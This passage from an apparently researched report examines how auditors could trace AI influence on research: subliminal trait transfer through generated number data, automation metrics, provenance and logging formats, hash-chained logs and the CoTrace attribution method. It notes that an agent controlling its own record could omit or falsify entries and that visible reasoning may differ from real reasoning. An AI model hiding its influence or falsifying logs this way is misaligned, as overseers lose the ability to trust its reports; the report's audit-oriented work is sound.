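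*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model standing instructions to love cats and think about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instructions. The student may then name cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

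Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, repeated the experiment with two-digit numbers and 100,000 training examples per teacher. When asked which animal it loved, the original model named a cat in 8% of answers. Students of a teacher that loved cats did so in 42%, and students of a teacher that hated cats in 39%, so in this case the numbers mainly passed on the topic rather than the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and in 3% if their teacher hated it.

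The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, and so with the same weights, the numerical values that training adjusts. A change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it generates. Training the student to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the student had a different base model, which fits this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found none between the OLMo and Qwen model families, in either direction. Qwen named cats in 2.0% of answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured cats, and in 1.2% afterwards.

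A larger set of comparisons suggests that a shared base model strengthens the effect but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models. They counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same version of the Pythia model, 97% of students met this threshold, and the median increase among them in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two versions differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

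Sharing a base model mattered less with a different training method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns at each position from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for matching models with this method, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The student gets a more direct signal because the teacher's probabilities cover animal names that never appear in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the signal greatly reduced the transfer.

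Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. The original experiments on openly available models used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and that it usually faded when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions used in training and in 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They conclude that the effect is fragile. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained a whole model, but that model was tiny by current standards. Many of their strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

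These experiments show that the route exists, but not how often it matters in a laboratory's own training, and the traits they tested were mostly harmless tastes in animals and colours. Even so, an auditor who reads a generated dataset and finds nothing suspicious has not ruled out influence from the model that wrote it. The auditor would also need to know which model wrote the data, how its developers had trained and instructed it, and whether the new model shares its base. Testing the teacher model's preferences is not enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

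Inspecting the final output may help here, unlike with a ranking or a dropped control. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weights with those of its base model and worked out which words the difference made more likely. Without access to the training data, they identified the trait of nearly every student. The method requires both sets of weights, and each student had learned from a teacher with only one implanted trait.

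### Metrics that ask about decisions

Where the trained model provides no such evidence, a laboratory could record AI's role in decisions as people make them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the governance research group GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. One tracks defects in AI-generated work, and three others relate more directly to AI's influence on earlier stages of research.

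The most relevant is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to scale up a training run, how to divide computing power between teams and whether to deploy a model. For each decision or type of decision, researchers would mark which of these statements apply:

- AI produced the initial options or proposals, and people chose among them.
- AI supplied analysis or brought data together in a way that informed the decision.
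- AI drafted memos or other documents for the decision.
- People adopted AI recommendations "without significant modification".
- AI raised risks or concerns "that changed the decision".

They would then rate how "crucial" the AI's involvement was and describe what oversight people had exercised over it.

This survey avoids the token problem, since a two-line recommendation counts as much as a long report. But none of the statements covers options that the AI left out. The last statement and the overall rating also require a counterfactual judgement, where self-report is weakest. The simpler questions, such as whether an AI drafted the options, should get better answers, especially if people answer at the time. Chan and colleagues suggest building the survey into existing approval procedures, such as the sign-off for a training run.

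They rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, mainly because each company must first define which decisions count and how to assess AI's part in them. They still include it among the easiest starting points for tracking how automation affects oversight. The survey's results would be highly sensitive because they could reveal a company's strategy, and they would not show whether the decisions were good.

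A second metric would use software to record how researchers spend their time, possibly with an AI that classifies what is on their screens. Some categories would cover the research itself, such as designing experiments, writing code and interpreting data. Others would cover work with AI, such as giving it instructions, reviewing its output and correcting its mistakes. A shift in time from the first group to the second would be strong evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues consider this metric moderately feasible, with staff privacy as one obstacle. The software would miss thinking done away from the computer and could not distinguish careful review from a cursory one. Like token counts, it would also fail to measure how much AI output influences later work, since a researcher can read an AI-ranked list of experiments in two minutes and then spend two months following it.

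The third metric is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human review each action requires. It would cover actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. This is moderately to highly feasible, because companies that use agents already have to make these decisions and need only write them down systematically. The main limitation is that practice may differ from policy, since managers may grant exceptions freely or people may approve requests without checking them properly. The list would also leave out advice, through which an AI with no authority to start a training run could still determine which run a person starts.

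More generally, the last task left to humans may be the one that matters most. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate nearly all of its research and still depend on people for high-level direction. If AI then took over that direction, progress might accelerate sharply while the metrics changed only slightly. This is a reason to report AI's role in setting direction separately, however little time or text it involves.

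All of these measures depend on honest reporting, but researchers and companies have considerable incentives to understate AI's role. Researchers may want credit for important decisions. Companies may fear government intervention if automation looks too advanced, and outsiders would find it hard to verify the data because companies would collect most of it themselves.

Companies can also have an incentive to report high figures, which help to sell AI products and attract staff. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. To reduce such distortions, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to run the surveys with a standard method, and that independent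 groups check the results.

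## What provenance records capture and what they leave out

A provenance record written during the work depends less on memory than a survey about AI's role taken afterward, and it can preserve options that a team rejected. But most existing formats describe either a finished item or a conversation with a model. An auditor of upstream influence also needs to know what someone chose to do after seeing the model's output, because that choice connects the conversation to the finished item.

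### The PROV model

The most widely used general vocabulary for these records is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

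Because ideas count as entities, PROV can describe a ranking or a rejected plan as easily as a file. The start of the ten-experiments example could look like this:

| PROV statement | Meaning in the example |
|---|---|
| used(ranking, candidate_list) | The ranking started from the team's ten experiments |
| wasGeneratedBy(ranked_list, ranking) | The ranking produced an ordered list |
| wasAssociatedWith(ranking, assistant) | The AI assistant did the ranking |
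| actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, team) | It did so for the team, which keeps some responsibility |
| used(selection, ranked_list) | The team consulted the list when choosing |
| wasGeneratedBy(chosen_three, selection) | The choice produced a set of three experiments |
| wasAssociatedWith(selection, team) | The team made the choice |
| wasDerivedFrom(chosen_three, ranked_list) | The list affected which three the team chose |

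Further statements would link the three experiments to their results, the results to the draft, and the AI reviewer's comment to the revision that removed the control. An auditor could then follow the links from the paper back to the ranked list. The seven experiments that never ran would still be in the candidate list.

Software or people can log the first seven statements in the table as events, but the eighth is a claim about influence. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. Derivation therefore requires more than a chain of use and production, and PROV does not specify how to establish the rest. The documentation of prov, a Python library for the model, lists an even more general relation, wasInfluencedBy. Anyone can write either statement into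 a record, whether or not it is true.

### Agent Trace, field by field

Programmers usually trace a line of code with git blame, which shows who last changed it. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, points out that git blame does not show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, is meant to provide that information. Thoughtworks reported early support for it in the coding tools Cline and OpenCode.

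The specification includes a sample record, whose main fields are as follows:

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | A Git commit | Fixes the version of the code that the line numbers refer to |
| File | src/utils/parser.ts | Locates the code |
| Line range | 42 to 67 | Marks the lines that one conversation produced |
| Contributor type | ai | Can be human, ai, mixed or unknown |
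| Model | anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | Names the provider and model |
| Conversation link | Conversation 12345 | Leads to the exchange that produced the lines |
| Content hash | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | Serves as a short fingerprint of the lines, so that tools can recognise them after they move |

To trace a line, a programmer uses git blame to find the revision that last changed it. They then look up the Agent Trace record for that revision and file, and find the range that contains the line.

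Many of these fields are optional. Cursor gives a minimal valid record that attributes lines 1 to 50 of a file to an AI without naming a model or linking to a conversation. An auditor could tell from it that an AI wrote the code, but not what anyone asked for or which other designs the AI proposed.

The line range is compulsory, so the format isn't useful for recording upstream influence. A rejected plan has no lines to attach to, and a fix that an engineer types after an AI review counts as human. The specification counts deletions as contributions, but every range needs a first and last line in the recorded version of the file, so if a team deletes 200 lines on an AI's advice, no lines remain to mark.

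A determined team could work around this by recording an empty list of ranges, which would pass the specification's formal checks, or by putting a note about a review comment in a free-form metadata field. But the standard lookup starts from a surviving line, so it would not lead an auditor to either. Cursor's sample software captures traces when files change, so it would miss a conversation that changed no file.

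### Formats that record the process

Other formats start from the work itself. One already covers a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, a case much like the ranked experiments. Before the printer adds a layer, a physics model simulates the consequences of several possible decisions and an analysis routine scores them. An AI agent then picks one, using the scores, its previous decisions and guidance from users. The agent's choices affect every layer, though the printed part contains none of its text.

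*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to record this process. It links each decision to the scores the agent received, the exact prompt and response, and the model and its settings. An auditor can trace a flaw back through the decisions that preceded it, or start from a bad decision and find everything it affected. The record also keeps the scored alternatives, so the auditor can see what the agent turned down. But the evaluation was preliminary, and the laboratory was still developing the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation.

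Many companies could more easily extend their existing monitoring. OpenTelemetry is an open standard under which software emits a timed record, called a span, for each operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a request to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extend this to agents. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, the agent operations include planning and using tools, and the conventions are still in development.

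The main drawback of these records is that they leave out the text by default. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes in its sample code that users must turn on the capture of prompts and responses. If they don't, the spans for the ten-experiments example might show which model the assistant used, how long it took and how many tokens it produced, but not the ranking. An auditor would know little more than that the team consulted a model shortly before it chose.

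In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a format centred on the conversation. The format records each session as an ordered list of messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. An agent's rejected plan would remain in the list as a message even if it led to no code. An optional second part lists files and line ranges, much as Agent Trace does. In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele said that the IETF had no cross-vendor standard for such records.

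Ordinary logs vary too much to replace a standard. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026), an earlier working copy of the draft, drew on 1,452 sessions from five coding agents. Logs from Cursor's agent had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names. An auditor with only those logs could not tell whether a plan came before or after the decision it supposedly influenced.

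*LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) focuses more on the human side of the conversation. An LLMography is meant to accompany a piece of work, as a bibliography does, and lists prompts, responses, human corrections, sources, revisions, and the suggestions the person accepted or rejected. In Bousmah's prototype, a user pastes in a conversation, and a language model scores it and labels it from A, for minimal AI assistance, to E, for insufficient traceability. Of 19 conversations by engineering students, 14 were labelled "co-produced" and none got an E. But the prototype assesses only what the user pastes in. Its reports include a warning that the analysis may be incomplete if someone shortened the conversation or used other AI tools.

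Xiao's writing tool, Reactant, avoids this problem for changes made through the tool, because it records each request as it carries it out. An author writes an instruction such as "shorten" next to a passage, and an AI agent makes the change. The tool stores this as one transaction, with the request, its location, both versions of the text and any available information about the model. The agent must also list what it added, deleted or reworded, and the software checks that these edits turn the old text into the new one.

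This list adds information that the two versions lack. An agent that corrects a misspelt word and one that deletes the word and writes a new one can leave identical text, and only the agent's own account distinguishes them. Xiao cautions that "verified" therefore means only consistent with the stored versions, not that the agent understood the request or correctly reported which words came from which. Unlike Agent Trace, Reactant can record a deletion, since it keeps the earlier text. But a researcher who reads a ranking and then runs an experiment has not edited a document, so Reactant has no transaction to store.

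Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, argue that such formats each capture only one side of the exchange. Their own format, HAIDL, represents an interaction as a change in the state of the work:

S(i) → S(i+1), through R(i), A(i) and F(i)

Here S(i) is the state before the interaction, R(i) is the person's request, A(i) is the AI's answer, F(i) is the person's assessment of that answer, and S(i+1) is the state afterwards. The states matter because similar conversations can accompany very different work. Two students could make nearly identical requests even if one asks for help after each error, changes the code and runs it again, while the other pastes in one answer after another without trying anything in between.

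Taufer and colleagues tried the format in a university course, where they recorded about 800 interactions by 35 students. In the ten-experiments example, S(i) would include the three experiments the team favoured before it saw the ranking, and S(i+1) the three it favoured afterwards. A difference between the two lists would be better evidence of influence than the ranking alone, although something else the team learned in the meantime could also explain it.

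### Ranking the formats by traceability

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) provides a scale for how well others can reconstruct a process. Xexéo designed the scale for text and did not rate these formats, so their positions in the table are approximate.

| Level | What exists | Formats that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | No record of the process | Agent Trace, for a ranking or comment that led to no AI-written lines |
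| T1 | Informal notes, too little to reconstruct the process | OpenTelemetry without prompts and responses |
| T2 | Prompts or excerpts | LLMography, from a pasted conversation |
| T3 | Full logs, the model's identity and intermediate versions | PROV-AGENT, Reactant and HAIDL, for work done through their tools |
| T4 | Provenance that outsiders can verify independently | The draft conversation format, if signed, complete and registered with an independent service |

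The level can differ between parts of a project. A laboratory could have T4 records for its code and T0 for its choice of experiments, so one label for the whole project would be misleading. Xexéo gave a T2 to the article that proposes the scale and disclosed that AI had provided conceptual support for it, so the record of that support was only partial.

A higher level does not necessarily mean better evidence of influence. T4 makes it easier to trust that a conversation is authentic, but a complete, signed conversation may contain nothing about what the person intended to do before it began. An auditor could learn more from an informal note of the team's three favourite experiments, written the day before the ranking, even though the note is only T1.

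### A minimum record for upstream influence

None of these formats requires everything an auditor would need to investigate the ranking. A minimum record can combine parts of them.

A provenance record should begin with a list of the options, including those the team rejected. The list must also show which options were available before the AI answered. Otherwise, an auditor who sees an AI's shortlist of five experiments cannot tell that the AI left out five others.

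The record also needs the exact version of the model, the full request, any standing instructions and the files the model read. An auditor who reads only "We asked an AI to rank them" can't tell whether someone told the model to favour cheap experiments. With the full details, the auditor may also be able to rerun the request, if the model is still available.

The exposure record should show who saw the AI's output, when, and how much of it. One person may see only the top three options in a message, while another reads all ten with the AI's reasons. Software can log that a list appeared on a screen, but not that anyone read it. If the decision-maker is an AI agent, the log can contain its entire input, though some of that input may not have affected the decision. The record should also include the note of what the person preferred before seeing the output.

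Last, the record needs the decision, the reason the person gave at the time, and a link to the resulting work. The reason should be in the person's own words, and should not be one that an AI drafted for them to approve. For the invented example, the whole record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Experiments E1 to E10, written by the team on 2 March |
| Earlier preference | Lead researcher, 3 March, 09:05: E4, E7, E2 |
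| Request | 09:10: "Rank these by how much we would learn for the cost." Full prompt, version 3, stored with the candidate list and budget |
| Model | Exact model version, standing instructions and settings stored |
| Output | 09:12: E4, E9, E2, E7, E1, E10, E3, E8, E5, E6. Reason for second place: "E9 tests the same claim as E7 at a third of the cost" |
| Exposure | Lead researcher opened the full answer at 09:15; a colleague received only the top three at 09:40 |
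| Decision | Lead researcher, 11:30: run E4, E9 and E2; reject the other seven |
| Stated reason | "E9 answers the same question as E7 for less money" |
| Resulting work | Runs 201 to 203; first draft of the paper |

This record shows that the lead researcher already favoured E4 and E2, so the ranking probably mattered little for those two. That leaves the replacement of E7 by E9 for an auditor to investigate. The auditor could also ask who decided that cost should count, since that criterion came from the request and not from the model. A log of the ranking alone would have shown that the team adopted all three of the AI's top choices, which would make the AI look more influential than this record suggests.

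A similar record for the dropped control would contain the plan that included it, the AI reviewer's comment, and the decision to remove it. It would link to two versions of the paper, because the later one contains no sign of the control.

Keeping such records for every suggestion would be impractical. Xexéo warns that detailed annotation can lead to fatigue, inconsistency and false precision. Software could fill in most of the fields, but people would still have to write down their earlier preference, their decision and their reason. A team might reasonably keep these records only for choices that would be expensive to reverse, such as which experiments to fund.

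### Detecting changes to a log

People who keep a record may later want to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length. Even a tiny change in the input gives a different string, and with a secure function nobody can in practice find a second input that gives the same one. If e(i) is the i-th event in the log, its hash is

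h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

with an agreed starting value, h(0). Each hash therefore depends on the event itself and on everything before it.

Suppose the log of the ranking has four events: the candidate list, the lead researcher's earlier preference, the AI's output and the decision. Someone later changes the earlier preference from E7 to E9, so that the AI appears to have changed nothing. The second event no longer matches h(2). If the person recalculates h(2), h(3) no longer matches, because h(2) was part of its input. Recalculating h(3) causes the same mismatch at h(4). Removing an event from the middle or reordering events also breaks the chain.

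Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, so an outsider must hold a copy of the latest one. That copy also guards against someone cutting events off the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The IETF's *Agent Record* (2026), another draft, describes a similar arrangement in which each event carries the hash of the one before it and a registry signs periodic checkpoints. Independent witnesses check that the checkpoints are consistent, sign them too, and publish their signatures outside the registry's control. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) also proposes signed records of agents' actions that outsiders can verify. The sample content hash in Agent Trace would be unsuitable for this purpose because it uses murmur3, which recognises data quickly but offers little protection against deliberate forgery.

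These methods protect what is in the log, whether or not it is true. Birkholz and colleagues note that nobody can detect changes made before signing, and that timestamps are only the signer's claim unless an outside service confirms them. An AI agent that controls its own recording can leave out or falsify entries, so their draft has a separate field for the tool that made the record. An auditor would want a recording tool that the agent cannot alter.

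A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the lead researcher consulted a second AI at 10:30 and did not record it, the decision at 11:30 would follow the first AI's output in the chain, and every hash would be correct.

### Unlogged tools and spoken advice

Provenance records can omit an AI's influence without anyone intending it. A researcher might ask a chatbot on a personal phone about the experiments and then, in a meeting, repeat its argument that experiment E7 will not tell the team much. The minutes would attribute the argument to the researcher, and colleagues who found it convincing would have no reason to think that an AI had influenced them.

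An empty log is hard to interpret. In the course that Taufer and colleagues studied, 37 of the 140 student-assignment pairs had no recorded AI interactions. The students' code helped distinguish those who were doing well alone from those who were stuck and had not asked for help. But code that ran successfully could also have come from a different chatbot, and neither the log nor the code would necessarily show that.

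PROV can record advice even when no copy of it exists. In W3C's definition, one activity "was informed by" another if something passed between them, even if the record does not specify what. The team could write wasInformedBy(selection, phone_chat) without a transcript of the chat. Someone still has to mention the chat, but a short question about outside advice, asked when the decision is made, would catch some of what the log missed.

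Records can also mark their gaps. When a document changes outside Xiao's tool, the tool labels the change an "unbound interval", which could be human editing or text pasted from elsewhere. Agent Trace has an "unknown" contributor type. Both labels are safer than treating everything unrecorded as human work. A laboratory could compare its project logs with its AI provider's usage records. If the provider lists 14 requests and the project log has 13, one is missing from the log. This would not catch requests made through a personal account.

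Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that auditors need to link what a user intended to what systems then did, even across organisational boundaries. This is hard when someone consults an AI on a personal phone and passes its advice on to the team in conversation. Tracing that advice with more software would require recording far more of people's private activity, which many would reject.

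### Possible influence and actual reasons

Even a complete log of the ranking would show only that the AI could have influenced the choice. The lead researcher saw the AI's argument for E9 at 09:15 and chose E9 at 11:30. In between, a colleague might have mentioned that E7 needed equipment the laboratory did not have. The log would look the same whether the AI's argument determined the choice or had no effect on it.

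Records can sometimes rule out influence. By W3C's definition, an entity cannot affect an activity that has not yet begun to use it. If a reliable record shows that the lead researcher had committed to E4, E9 and E2 before anyone on the team saw the ranking, the ranking did not cause that choice. The lack of a recorded path from the ranking to the choice is much weaker evidence, because the ranking might have reached the team in a way that nobody logged.

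The reasons in a record also need checking. The August 2026 version of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues lists several problems auditors may face, including that an agent's visible reasoning might differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning, so auditors cannot read it without the provider's help. In the example, the assistant said it preferred E9 to E7 because of the cost. An auditor could run the stored request again several times with a much higher cost for E9. If E9 still came second, cost was probably not the reason for its rank.

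People's stated reasons have a similar weakness. In the farming trial, specialists repeated the agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent. The lead researcher's reason for choosing E9 is almost the same as the AI's, which gives an auditor good grounds to suspect influence. The auditor would notice the similarity only because the record includes both statements and their times. But E9 may have been the cheaper way to answer the question, in which case the lead researcher could have reached the same conclusion alone.

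## Tracing who shaped the goals in a conversation log

A conversation between a researcher and an AI can contain hundreds of messages, of which only a few may have set the work's goals. CoTrace, a method Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, uses language models to find those messages and divide the credit for them. In the case of the hypothetical student whose essay took its thesis from an AI, CoTrace would need the conversation with the AI, not the essay.

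### Goals as lists of requirements

CoTrace represents a goal as a pair, g = (o, R). The outcome, o, is what the person and the AI are trying to produce, such as a one-day itinerary for Manhattan. R is a set of requirements, each the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as including a rest stop after lunch. A large outcome can contain smaller ones with their own requirements, such as a plan for the afternoon.

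This structure links each part of a goal to the message in which it appeared. The method counts a goal only if someone states it, and a condition only if someone treats it as binding. For example, "no more than three" would count, but a condition introduced with "ideally" or "maybe" would not.

### The four stages

CoTrace first extracts outcomes and actions. A language model reads the conversation four turns at a time and splits each message into actions, the smallest things a speaker does in it, such as asking, suggesting or supplying code. The model then assigns each action an outcome and a role. A "shaper" proposes goals, ideas or constraints, an "executor" carries them out, and "other" covers the rest.

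Next, the model lists the requirements for each outcome and records when someone creates, revises or deletes one. Deletions are useful to an auditor. For example, if a team told its AI reviewer that the paper must include a control experiment and later dropped that requirement, the record would show both steps, which do not appear in the paper.

The third stage identifies earlier actions that influenced each requirement. Software scores how similar in meaning each earlier turn is to the turn that created the requirement, and discards turns that score below 0.5. A language model then scores each remaining action 4 or 5 if it is directly connected to the requirement, 1 to 3 if the connection is implicit, and 0 if there is none. Actions in the turn that created the requirement automatically score 5. The model also scores later actions that carry out the requirement.

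Finally, CoTrace adds up the scores:

M(p, role, r) = Σ I(a → r), summed over the actions a that speaker p took in that role

Here r is a requirement, I(a → r) is the influence score of action a on r, and M is the speaker's contribution to r in that role. Adding M across all the requirements for an outcome gives the speaker's contribution to that outcome.

### A worked example

Suppose the lead researcher in the ten-experiments example asks an assistant for a shortlist of exactly three. The assistant returns a list and remarks that E9 tests the same claim as E7 at a third of the cost. The researcher replies that the three must all test different claims. The assistant then delivers a final shortlist and adds that the team must repeat each experiment at least five times. With invented scores on CoTrace's scale, the shaping contributions might be:

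| Requirement | Researcher | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three experiments | 5 (created it) | 0 |
| All test different claims | 5 (created it) | 3 (remark about E7 and E9) |
| At least five repeats of each | 2 (request for a shortlist) | 5 (created it) |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The assistant's share of the shaping is 8 out of 20 points, or 40%. But the model might have labelled the remark about E9 as execution, since the assistant was supplying a list that the researcher had requested. The remark's 3 points would then count as execution, and the assistant's share of the shaping would fall to 5 out of 17, or 29%. The share would be the same if the similarity filter had discarded the remark.

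Each requirement carries the same weight, so the total also depends on how many there are. If the assistant had added one more routine condition with the same scores as the five repeats, its share would have risen to 48%. But the condition about different claims, which ruled out running both E7 and E9, may have mattered more than any number of routine ones.

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) give no overall AI share in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* because, they argue, a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and an author's final approval have no common unit. Their alternative, a "dialog report", counts corrections by the human and by the AI separately, where a correction is a message that changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for accepting a result. It also quotes the turning points and describes what each side contributed to them. Such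 a report would be harder to compare across projects, but an auditor could check each entry against the log.

### Direct and indirect influence

An action has direct influence when it states or changes a requirement, and indirect influence when it leads the other party to state one. In the worked example, the researcher wrote the condition about different claims, so counting who wrote each requirement would give the assistant no credit for it. CoTrace gives the assistant 3 points because the assistant's remark prompted the condition.

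Kim and colleagues found 11 recurring patterns of indirect influence and grouped them into four families. One of the researchers then classified 60 requirements, 30 that users created under an AI's influence and 30 that an AI created under a user's influence. The examples in the table come from the ten-experiments case.

| Family | Example | Users' requirements | AI's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
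| Underspecified intent | The researcher asks for "cheap" experiments, and the AI sets a limit of $500 each | 13% | 47% |
| Artifact-triggered elaboration | The AI delivers a ranked list, and the researcher notices that the top three share a dataset and requires a second one | 60% | 7% |
| Problem-triggered revision | The AI reports that E7 needs too much memory, and the researcher requires every experiment to fit on one machine | 0% | 3% |
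| Interactional steering | The AI offers a cheap plan and a quick one, and the researcher makes speed a condition | 10% | 37% |

The rest were unclear. The sample is small, but it suggests that an AI most often influences people's requirements by giving them something to react to. A model would probably label delivering a draft or a list as execution, which adds nothing to the AI's shaping total under the formula, however much it influenced the person. CoTrace's shaping shares may therefore leave out much of the most common kind of indirect influence.

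### Results from 638 conversations

The conversations came from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 142,808 chats that people had made public through share links. Kim and colleagues kept 638 English conversations that had at least eight messages and stayed on one topic in programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The OpenAI conversations used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the Google ones used Gemini models up to version 2.5. The model versions behind the Grok and Perplexity conversations are unknown. All the chats date from October 2025 or earlier, so the results describe much weaker systems than those AI laboratories use now. Yan and colleagues caution that people probably share the conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

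The AI systems did 11% to 26% of the goal shaping, depending on the task, and 96% to 99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall outcome, contributed more to smaller outcomes, and contributed most to individual requirements. In data analysis they supplied 47% of the requirements, and they overtook users as the conversations went on. Kim and colleagues' ICML abstract gives only about 10% for shaping "at the macro level", so the figure depends heavily on the level measured.

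Many of the AI's requirements were technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment or checks for correctness, and in technical tasks some kinds of requirement came mostly from the AI. In a research project, details like these, such as how many times to repeat an experiment, can decide a result without anyone discussing them.

The AI's share of the requirements also depends on how the person asks. In simulated conversations, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro playing both user and assistant, the assistant normally created 31% of the requirements, but 51% when the simulated user steered with open questions and 70% when the user gave only vague preferences. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions, found similar differences among real users. The most common type kept a stable goal and corrected the agent meticulously, but others were "vague requesters" who left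 decisions to it. A laboratory's AI share could therefore rise because its staff had begun writing shorter requests, even if the model had not changed.

A higher share does not mean better work. In the simulations, the number of requirements a session produced had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the quality of the result.

### Why agents seemed to shape less than chatbots

Kim and colleagues compared the public chats with sessions in which people worked with a tool-using agent. The agent sessions came from the project behind *Collaborative Gym* (2024) and used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the AI's share of the requirements.

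| Task | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

This is surprising, because an agent makes more choices on its own. The groups of people and the tasks also differed, but a simulation that held the tasks constant found a similar gap. Assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements if they had to send a message before using a tool, and to 24.5% if they could act without sending a message first. Those that could act first mostly sent messages afterwards, to report what they had done.

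Kim and colleagues conclude that agents exercise less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace recognises only requirements that someone states, so part of the gap may come from the method. If an agent runs each experiment five times without first announcing that "each experiment must run five times", CoTrace may not register a requirement. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system can also shape what a user wants without taking the initiative, by silently filling in a default. The paper reviewed 198 human-AI systems and found that they rarely tracked who had contributed what to a jointly formed intention.

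Agents have a larger role by other measures. *Collaborative Gym* scores how evenly a person and an agent share the initiative, from 0 (one takes it all) to 1 (they share it equally). Its GPT-4o agent and the people working with it scored 0.74 on data analysis, while a 94% to 6% split would score about 0.33. The two results do not contradict each other, because this measure counts messages that direct the work, not requirements.

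Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts decisions instead. It used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The newer models and the focus on coding may explain some of the difference from Kim and colleagues' results. But this approach can also credit an agent with a choice that it never announced as a requirement.

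### How far to trust the AI judge

CoTrace uses language models, mainly GPT-5.2, to identify requirements and who influenced them. One of its developers checked samples from 37 conversations and accepted 96.6% of the extracted goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels. The check did not measure how many requirements the models missed. Six of the nine incorrect influence labels credited the wrong speaker. Some of these gave the user the main credit when the AI had turned the user's broad goal into concrete requirements.

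Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the judge's output to see how much they changed the results. Even with errors in 30% of the items, the AI's share of the shaping moved by only 0.7 percentage points. But random errors can cancel each other out, so this test would not reveal a consistent bias. For example, a judge that regularly credited users with the AI's ideas would understate the AI's share.

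Replacing the judge is more informative. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet extracted requirements from the same actions, the sets of actions it linked to those requirements overlapped with GPT-5.2's by 70% on average, compared with 28% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Llama-3.1-8B found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

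The judges agreed better when they all scored the same list of requirements. Claude and GPT-5.2 ranked conversations by the user's contribution to shaping, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.84. CoTrace is therefore more useful for comparing conversations scored by the same capable judge than for determining what percentage of the shaping an AI did in one of them.

### What changed when people saw their scores

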